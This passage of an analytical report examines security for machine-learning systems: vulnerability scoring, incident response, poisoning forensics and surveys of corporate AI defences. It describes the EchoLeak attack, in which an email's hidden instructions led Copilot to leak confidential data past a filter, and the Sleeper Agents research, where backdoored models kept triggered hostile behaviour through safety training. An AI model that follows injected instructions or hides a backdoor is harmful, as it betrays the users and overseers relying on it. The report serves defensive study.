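The theft could therefore rank as low, medium or high. Both choices are hard to make when the target is a model. A copy that agrees with the original on 90% of inputs might be a limited loss to a company that changes its model every week, but a serious one to a retailer whose business depends on its algorithm. An attack that took a researcher months to develop may also take the next person only an afternoon to repeat.

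Rating the severity of an attack that works only some of the time is easier than it first appears. If a hidden instruction works once in 200 attempts, an attacker who sends 1,000 payments has a 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993). A low success rate limits an attacker only when each attempt is expensive or likely to attract attention. CVSS 4.0, released in 2023 by FIRST, the association of incident response teams that maintains it, has a field for attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's control, including those that may need several attempts.

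OWASP has proposed a separate AI Vulnerability Scoring System, aimed mainly at agents. It starts from a CVSS score and adjusts it for features such as how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use. This makes sense because an agent's tools largely determine how much harm a hidden instruction can do. But the adjustments add judgements to a score that already depends heavily on judgement. Two analysts could disagree about an agent's independence as easily as about the value of a copied model.

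Microsoft also published its own "bug bar" for deciding how urgently to treat attacks on machine learning. A company can use such a scale to set priorities among its own products, but customers can use it to compare suppliers only if those suppliers adopt it.

### EchoLeak, from report to fix

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how the existing system can handle a vulnerability in an AI product. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their emails and files. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could use Copilot to obtain confidential information.

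The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee did not have to open it or click on anything. When they later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email along with the company's own documents, follow the instructions and produce an answer that leaked some of the confidential material outside the company. The attack got past several safeguards, including a filter meant to recognize malicious instructions.

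Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and gave it a critical CVSS score of 9.3. It fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published the record in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

By the standards of 2020, this was a success. The researchers had somewhere to report the flaw, the public learned about it under one name, and a fix reached every customer at once. A company with a model on millions of phones could not have delivered a fix so easily. But customers of a hosted service can't check a version number or test the repair themselves, so they have to rely on the supplier's word that the flaw is gone and that nobody exploited it.

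The case also fits the CVE rules better than many attacks on models. The leak of company data received a CVE number because it broke a rule that every customer would expect the product to enforce. Evading Copilot's filter alone would probably not have qualified, since no such filter catches everything.

Microsoft could close this route out of the service, but it could not remove the weakness in the underlying language model. According to the prompt injection entry in CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, there is often "no way for the model to differentiate" malicious text from the rest of a prompt. Another researcher might find a different route, which could then receive its own number and fix. The register would list these routes as separate flaws in Copilot, although they shared a cause that none of the fixes had removed.

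The repair was still worthwhile. If an assistant follows a hidden instruction but cannot send anything outside the company, the worst result may be a misleading answer.

### What responders should isolate and preserve

A security team that discovers ransomware first looks for other machines connected to the infected one, then disconnects the infected machine and keeps it for examination. Siva Kumar and colleagues explain that both steps are harder for machine learning, because other systems often depend on a model's output. If a bank uses a fraud classifier both to screen payments and to set credit limits, poisoning the classifier will affect both. Disconnecting it would leave the bank to accept every payment or refuse them all, unless it had a simpler set of rules ready as a substitute.

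Microsoft's 2020 interview study suggested research into running models in separate containers, so that one compromised model could not harm the others. A container can stop malicious code in a model file from reaching other programs, but it can't stop a fraud classifier from passing on a wrong score, because passing on scores is the classifier's job.

Two guides have since appeared. In January 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published its *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains how companies can voluntarily tell the agency and its partners about attacks on AI systems and includes checklists of what to report. It addresses the lack of a trusted place for companies to exchange such information, a problem Musser and colleagues had described. But because the playbook is mainly about sharing information, a responder at the bank would learn whom to tell and what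 to include, but much less about what to do with the classifier.

The second guide, the *AI Incident Response Framework*, is closer to what the 2020 study recommended. The Coalition for Secure AI, whose members include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, released it in late 2025. The framework adapts the usual stages of incident response to AI systems and advises teams to record prompts, model activity, tool calls and changes to an assistant's stored memory. Responders need these records because a language model's answers vary, so they may not be able to recreate the attack later.

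Applied to the bank, this kind of advice might produce the following plan:

| Attack | Isolate | Preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud ring poisons the classifier | Stop retraining and return to an earlier version | Each version of the model, its training data, and the accounts and merchants involved |
| Customer copies the classifier | Restrict the accounts and return less precise scores | Every query and answer, with the account and time |
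| Payment message manipulates the assistant | Cut off its access to accounts and email | The message, tool calls, returned data, summary and stored memory |

The bank would have to preserve the evidence before making repairs, because retraining the classifier immediately might overwrite the only copy of the poisoned version. Routine updates also destroy evidence when a company replaces a model and deletes the old one. A bank that keeps its network logs for a year but its models for a month could know who logged in but be unable to examine what they did to the classifier.

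Musser and colleagues warn against handing AI incidents to existing security teams without extra training, because recognizing an attack on a model may require knowledge of data science. The bank's responders would know how to disconnect a server, but they might need the classifier's developers to tell them which version to restore.

### Tracing the cause

Siva Kumar and colleagues mostly raised questions about forensics without answering them. They asked whether an investigator should examine the model file, the queries, the training data, the model's design, the activity records, the hardware or every program on the affected system. They expected the answer to depend on the software used to build the model, how it learned and where it ran.

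A company that has kept its old models can narrow the search considerably. Suppose the bank retrains its classifier every two weeks and discovers that it now accepts large night-time payments it used to block. It has 26 versions from the past year:

1. Investigators run a set of old fraudulent night-time payments through the version from the middle of the year.
2. If that version blocks them, the change came later, and if it accepts them, the change came earlier.
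3. They repeat the test on the middle version of the remaining half. Five tests are enough, because 2⁵ is 32.
4. They compare the training data of the first bad version with that of the version before it, and look for new records that resemble the payments in question.
5. They retrain the bad version without those records. If the scores recover, the records were probably the cause.

The method could lead the bank to the fraud ring's 35 payments, but only if the bank already knew which behaviour had changed. It works best when the change is sudden. If the ring had added only one or two payments to each version, the bank would have no obvious place to start. A backdoor would be harder to investigate, because investigators would first have to find the trigger.

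Customers of a cloud service can do little of this themselves. They have their own queries and the answers, but the provider holds the model, its earlier versions and the training data. A contract that names who is responsible for security would help an investigator only if it also required the provider to keep this material and hand it over, or at least examine it on request.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also doubted that analysts could use their usual methods to identify the people behind an attack on a model. The distillation cases of 2026 suggest that they sometimes can, since Anthropic said it had relied largely on IP addresses and other evidence used to investigate ordinary attacks. Poisoned text on a public website may leave investigators far less evidence, because the author may have posted it years before anyone trained a model on it, and the developer's copy of the page may not include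 the author's IP address.

### Why repair is still hard

Microsoft withdrew Tay, but few companies can do the same with a model they depend on. Musser and colleagues expected many companies to keep using models with known weaknesses and try to limit the harm.

The most thorough repair for poisoning is to delete the harmful records and retrain the model from scratch. Retraining takes the bank little compute, and without the ring's 35 payments the score for large night-time payments returns to 75%.

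Retraining a large language model is very expensive. The computation needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. In the 2025 experiments by Souly and colleagues, the largest model had about 22 times as many parameters as the smallest and trained on about 22 times as much text. Retraining the largest would therefore take around 470 times as much computation as retraining the smallest, although 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor in either.

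Researchers have looked for ways to remove the influence of particular records from a model without full retraining, which they call machine unlearning. One approach, by Bourtoule and colleagues, divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions. To remove one record, the developer retrains only the model trained on it. With 20 equal parts, this takes about a twentieth of the computation needed for full retraining.

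That works well when a customer asks a company to delete their data, but badly when poisoned documents are scattered through the training data. If 250 poisoned documents fall at random among 20 parts, the chance that a given part contains none of them is 0.95²⁵⁰, or less than one in 300,000. The developer would almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models.

Other methods adjust the trained model to weaken the influence of chosen records. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several of these on image classifiers and language models. They specified which records were poisoned, which a real developer might not know, and the methods still failed to remove the effects reliably. A model's parameters reflect all of its training data together, so no group of them belongs only to the poisoned records.

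Further training can also fail to repair a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write insecure code or produce hostile text in response to a trigger. The behaviour survived standard safety training, most persistently in the largest models. When the researchers searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and trained the models against it, some models became better at recognizing the exact trigger, which hid the behaviour at other times. A developer who checked only the prompts used in training would have thought the repair had worked.

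The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in 2026 also survived clean fine-tuning, whereas further clean pretraining slowly weakened those of Souly and colleagues. Developers therefore can't safely assume that ordinary later training will remove a backdoor. The studies used different models, triggers and amounts of training, so their results don't provide a reliable rule for how much clean data is enough.

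A repair can also make a model worse at its normal work. Suppose the bank cannot retrain its poisoned classifier this week, so it lowers the threshold for blocking a payment from 50% to 35%. This blocks the ring's payments, which now score 40%. But if 10,000 other payments a month score between 35% and 50%, and 40% of them are fraudulent, the bank will also block 6,000 honest payments a month. Adversarial training can likewise reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Musser and colleagues knew of no established process for weighing such losses against the gain in security.

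Training a new model may not remove an old weakness. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite work by Nicolas Papernot and others showing that an adversarial example made for one model often fools another trained for the same task. If a thief has found a combination of amount, time and merchant that the bank's classifier accepts, the replacement may accept it too, because it was trained on largely the same payments. The bank can test the combinations it knows about before releasing the new version, but the thief may have found others.

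## What organizations report having in place in 2025 and 2026

A company in 2026 can look up attacks in ATLAS, scan a downloaded model for malicious code and follow a published plan for responding to incidents. Several surveys cover whether companies take such steps, but none of those below repeats the questions Microsoft put to 28 organizations for its 2020 study. Most also use the general term "AI", which includes a bank's fraud classifier, the assistant that summarizes its payment messages, and an employee's use of ChatGPT to work on a letter.

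### British businesses

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took the most care over its sample. Its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, selected at random and interviewed between August and December 2025. The survey excluded sole traders and most public bodies, and DSIT weighted the answers to match the country's businesses and charities as a whole.

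Of the businesses, 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were in the process of doing so and 6% were considering it. DSIT asked all three groups whether they had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks of using AI. Across the three groups, 24% did, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. Charities gave similar answers.

The 24% is not the share of AI users with such practices, because DSIT also put the question to businesses that had no AI yet. But the figures do set an upper limit:

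- businesses with practices for AI: 0.31 × 0.24 ≈ 0.074, or 7.4% of all businesses
- their share of AI users, if every one of them already used AI: 0.074 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 0.35, or 35%

At least two thirds or so of the British businesses that used AI therefore reported no practices for its risks.

The businesses that did report AI security practices may not have been protecting their models, as an earlier government survey suggests. For DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), researchers telephoned 350 businesses, 239 of which used AI, in January and February 2024. Of those 239, 40% said they had security practices specifically for AI, 47% said they did not, and 13% were unsure. The researchers then asked the 150 businesses that had such practices, or intended to, what the practices were. The most common answers were firewalls for AI (27%) and keeping personal data from third parties (19%), and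 29% did not know. The published list of answers does not mention checking training data for poisoning or limiting queries to prevent model theft.

The drop from 40% to 24% is not evidence that British companies became less careful. In 2024 the researchers chose sectors where they expected heavy AI use or where an attack could seriously harm society. They deliberately included many medium and large businesses and did not correct for this. Only 3% of the businesses they called completed an interview, and they asked only those already using AI about existing practices.

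The 2024 survey is more useful for the reasons businesses gave. Among those with no practices for AI and no plans for any, 14% had not considered the matter or did not know enough about it, 14% did not use AI for anything sensitive, and 10% thought their general security covered it. The second and third reasons may be sensible, depending on the business. When all respondents were asked what security features they expected AI companies to build into their products, 39% said none in particular and 33% were unsure. Some of Microsoft's interviewees had wrongly assumed their cloud provider would handle security, whereas most of the survey's respondents named no specific feature they expected from a provider.

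### Surveys repeated from one year to the next

The clearest sign of improvement comes from the *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, which the World Economic Forum produced with the consultancy Accenture. In it, 64% of respondents said their organization had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% the year before. The report gives the same question for both figures. The 64% consists of 40% whose organizations review their tools periodically and 24% whose organizations assess them once.

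A rise of 27 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. With 804 respondents, the 2026 figure has a random error of about three points either way, and even a sample of 200 the year before would have had an error of only about seven.

A change in who answered could still explain part of the rise. The World Economic Forum does not describe a random sample, and it explains its method only for the 2026 edition. Respondents came from 92 countries and included 316 chief information security officers (CISOs), 105 chief executives, academics and people from civil society. The Forum thanks 14 outside organizations for contributing to the survey, including professional associations and Saudi Arabia's cybersecurity authority. If these organizations helped find respondents, different partners would have brought in different people.

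An organization can also answer yes to the question with only a minimal process. A bank could do so, for example, because it sends the supplier of its payment assistant a standard questionnaire. A single assessment before deployment would miss anything that happened later, such as a fraud ring poisoning the data for the next version of the classifier.

The Forum's claim that AI vulnerabilities were the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025 is weaker. It rests on the 87% of respondents who thought the risk had increased, the highest share for any risk on the list. Respondents did not estimate the size of the increase, so a small increase that everyone noticed would score higher than a large one that only half noticed. When the Forum asked chief executives which security issue with generative AI concerned them most, 15% chose the technical security of the AI systems themselves, well behind leaks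 of personal data (30%) and better-equipped attackers (28%).

*State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, reports the results of another repeated survey, by Darktrace, which sells security software. In this one, the share of security leaders who said their organization had a formal AI policy fell slightly from the year before, to 37%. The two surveys' results could both be right, because a policy typically tells employees what they may do with AI, while an assessment examines a product.

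SANS, which trains security staff, has also begun a yearly survey of AI adoption, governance and workforce practices. It polled 536 practitioners for the second edition in 2026, which had 14 corporate sponsors, including Microsoft, Google and Zenity.

DSIT's figure of 24% may become the best measure of change, because the department runs its survey every year with much the same method. DSIT first asked about AI in 2025. The share would reach 62% if every business that planned to introduce practices within a year did so, but companies often do less than they plan.

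### What security companies found

Pentera sells software that tests companies' defences, and its *AI is Spreading Faster Than Companies Can Secure it, CISO Survey Finds* (2026) describes the company as the market leader in this field. In December 2025, a research firm surveyed security executives at 300 American companies with at least 3,000 employees for Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026). The executives were recruited from a business research panel and took about eight minutes on average to answer.

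Pentera asked whether they had specific technical controls or security tools to defend their "AI ecosystem". They could choose more than one answer:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Existing tools not made for AI | 75% |
| Evaluating tools for AI security | 64% |
| No technical controls for AI | 33% |
| Dedicated tools for protecting AI | 11% |

The first and third answers add up to 108%, so at least 8% of respondents said both that they used existing tools to protect AI and that they had no technical controls for it. They may have read the third answer as covering only controls made specifically for AI. Either way, respondents understood the choices differently, which makes all four percentages less certain.

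Relying on existing tools can be reasonable. Most of the tasks in NIST's 2024 guide were ordinary security work, and access controls protect a file of model weights much as they protect any other file. But an ordinary intrusion detection tool would not detect that 35 undisputed payments had changed what the bank's fraud classifier blocks.

Pentera also asked executives to pick their two biggest barriers to securing AI. Half chose a lack of internal expertise, 48% a lack of visibility into how their company used AI, 36% a lack of dedicated tools and 30% unclear testing methods. Only 17% chose budget. The share facing each barrier could be higher, because executives could pick only two.

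The results on testing are harder to reconcile. About half of the executives (52%) said they had penetration testers test their AI systems, but only 4% said their offensive security program tested no AI-related scenarios. One reason is that the scenarios included phishing emails written by AI, which a company can test without involving its own models. But 68% said they tested prompt injection or other manipulation of language models, which is still more than the 52% who used penetration testers. Some companies may give that work to a red team instead, or some respondents may have overstated their testing.

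Of the 225 companies that reported an intrusion in the previous two years, 18%, or about 40, said it had affected their AI systems. That figure could include intrusions that did not target a model, such as one that reached a server that also ran a chatbot. When academic researchers asked practitioners to describe such incidents a few years earlier, most of the cases with enough detail to classify were data breaches or other conventional attacks.

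Pentera benefits if readers conclude they need more testing, and some of its presentation encourages that conclusion. It reports that 80% of companies that ran penetration tests every quarter were at least somewhat confident in their AI security, against 71% of those that tested once a year. These figures measure confidence rather than protection, and companies that test more often may differ in other ways. The title of its press release also suggests that companies were falling behind, although 55% of the executives said their AI systems were at least as well protected as the rest of their IT, and 44% said they were less protected.

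SandboxAQ, another company that sells security software, surveyed more than 100 senior security leaders in the United States and the EU in 2025. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports that 79% of the organizations used AI in production, 28% had carried out a full security assessment specific to AI, and 6% had a comprehensive "AI-native" security strategy. The article's title presents the 6% as the share with any AI protection, but most of the organizations relied on traditional security tools, which provide some protection, though perhaps not enough.

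### Large and small organizations

Ordinary security varies greatly with company size. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 76% of large British businesses had a formal plan for responding to incidents, compared with 21% of those with fewer than ten employees. Only 13% of all businesses had done any penetration testing in the previous year, so testing of AI systems must be rare outside large companies. Pentera's 52% comes from a group whose members all spent at least $50,000 a year on penetration testing.

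Larger companies also have more AI to protect. About 45% of large British businesses had adopted AI tools, more than twice the share among all British businesses. Among Pentera's companies, 31% of those with 10,000 or more employees used AI across the whole organization, compared with 12% of those with fewer than 5,000. Limited visibility into their own AI was a problem for 57% of the largest companies, compared with 78% of the smaller group.

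There is less evidence about defences made for AI. In DSIT's 2024 survey, 31% of AI users with fewer than ten employees had practices specifically for AI, compared with 40% of all users. Small companies also have fewer people to do the work. The World Economic Forum reports that 46% of small organizations lacked cybersecurity skills, against 29% of large ones, although that question was about security in general. (The Forum's figure of 54% for insufficient skills is about using AI as a defensive tool, so it should not be read as agreement with Pentera's 50%.)

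However, large companies are not necessarily prepared, as was also true in 2020. Only 11% of the companies in Pentera's survey had dedicated tools, though all had at least 3,000 employees. Many small businesses may need very little protection. One told DSIT's interviewers that its only AI was a website chatbot so restricted that using it was "like talking to our website". Such a business has no training data to poison unless the supplier retrains the chatbot on its conversations.

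Government bodies are the group with the least data. Most of those in Microsoft's sample gave no usable answer, DSIT left almost all of them out, and Pentera surveyed companies. The World Economic Forum did include the public sector, where 23% of organizations described their general cyber resilience as insufficient, compared with 11% in the private sector.

### The results beside those of 2020

The table groups the main results by the 2020 question they come closest to. Siva Kumar and colleagues reported no count for testing.

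| Subject | Survey and sponsor | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 2020 study (Microsoft) | 25 organizations with usable answers | They secure their machine learning systems | 12% |
| Tools | Pentera (sells security testing) | 300 US security executives | Dedicated tools for protecting AI | 11% |
| Tools | DSIT, 2025 (UK government) | British businesses using, adopting or considering AI | Practices for managing AI's risks | 24% |
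| Knowledge | 2020 study | 28 organizations | Working knowledge of adversarial machine learning | 18% |
| Knowledge | Pentera | As above | Lack of expertise is one of the two biggest barriers | 50% |
| Staff | 2020 study | 28 organizations | Ready to assign staff to adversarial machine learning | 21% |
| Staff | Pentera | As above | Securing AI will add staff in 2026 | 35% |
| Testing | World Economic Forum (with Accenture) | 804 executives, officials and academics | A process for assessing AI tools before deployment | 64% |
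| Testing | Pentera | As above | Penetration testers target AI systems | 52% |
| Testing | SandboxAQ (sells security software), in BetaNews | Over 100 US and EU security leaders | A full assessment specific to AI | 28% |

The results on testing depend heavily on the wording. In three surveys from the same year, they range from 28% for a "full" assessment to 64% for having a process.

It is tempting to compare 12% in 2020 with Pentera's 11% and conclude that nothing has changed. Suppose Microsoft had drawn its 25 organizations at random from a large population. Some share *p* of that population would have said that they secured their systems, and a sample of 25 could easily give a somewhat different figure. A result of 12% is compatible with any value of *p* for which:

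|0.12 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 25)

This holds for values from about 4% to 30%, the 95% Wilson interval. (A simpler textbook formula gives an impossible lower end, below zero.) The same calculation for Pentera's 300 companies gives about 8% to 15%. The true share could therefore have more than tripled, from 4% to 15%, or fallen by almost three quarters, from 30% to 8%.

The staffing figures are no more conclusive. Six of 28 gives an interval of about 10% to 40%, which includes Pentera's 35%.

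Larger samples would help, but only if the question stayed the same. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 12% to 20%, a researcher would need random samples of about 330 organizations in each year. Neither Microsoft nor Pentera sampled at random, and the two surveys differ in more basic ways:

- **Organizations.** Microsoft's sample mixed large and small organizations and leaned towards cybersecurity. Pentera's companies were all large and American.
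- **Questions.** A bank that had written its own checks for poisoned payments could have told Microsoft that it secured its systems, but it might not have told Pentera that it had dedicated tools. A bank that had bought such a tool and never switched it on could have given the opposite answers.
- **Systems.** Most of Microsoft's organizations built their own models. Pentera's "AI ecosystem" can include products in which a supplier controls the model. In DSIT's 2024 survey, buying software or a ready-made system was the most common way to adopt every type of AI.
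- **People.** Microsoft tried to include developers as well as security staff. Pentera asked one executive, who may not know what the developers test.

### Why the reported gap can stay wide

An organization that says it lacks the right tools is comparing what it has with what it thinks it needs, and both can grow at once. In 2020 the bank had only its fraud classifier to protect. The classifier needed four measures: checks on new training data, limits on queries, tests before each release, and records of each user's queries. The bank had one of them. By 2026 it has all four, but it has also added an assistant that reads payment messages. The assistant needs limits on what it can look up, logs of its tool calls, tests for prompt injection, and a scan of the model file, and the bank has put only the first in place.

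| | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures needed | 4 | 8 |
| Measures in place | 1 | 5 |
| Measures missing | 3 | 3 |

The bank has gone from having a quarter of what it needs to having more than half, but in both years it could honestly answer "no" when asked whether it had the right tools.

Learning about attacks can widen the reported gap further. A security manager who has never heard of membership inference will not report lacking a defence against it, but may do so after a training course, even though the company is no more exposed than before. The World Economic Forum has some evidence of this effect. Chief executives who rated their organization's resilience as high ranked AI vulnerabilities as their greatest cyber concern, while those who rated it as insufficient ranked them fourth. But these are self-ratings, and the published percentages fit groups of 27 and 16 people. Executives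 with weak defences may also be right to worry more about fraud and ransomware, which they ranked first and second.

New users of AI can also pull down the average. Suppose 200 companies in an industry use AI and 60 of them, or 30%, protect it properly. A few years later, 100 of those 200 companies do so, but 300 others have started using AI and only 30 of them protect it:

(100 + 30) ÷ (200 + 300) = 26%

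The share has fallen from 30% to 26%, although the original companies have improved a lot and the newcomers previously had no AI to protect.

What counts as a dedicated tool is also changing. If a bank's firewall supplier adds a filter for prompt injection, the bank gains an AI defence without buying a separate product. Its security chief might then tell Pentera that the bank relies on existing tools. Pentera's 11% could therefore stay low even if protection became common.

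Asking about particular measures would avoid some of these problems, because the meaning of such questions changes less when a company adds new systems. Pentera's question about testing for prompt injection comes closest. But Pentera, DSIT and the World Economic Forum do not report how many organizations check their training data for poisoning or limit queries to prevent model theft, the two attacks that Microsoft's respondents feared most.
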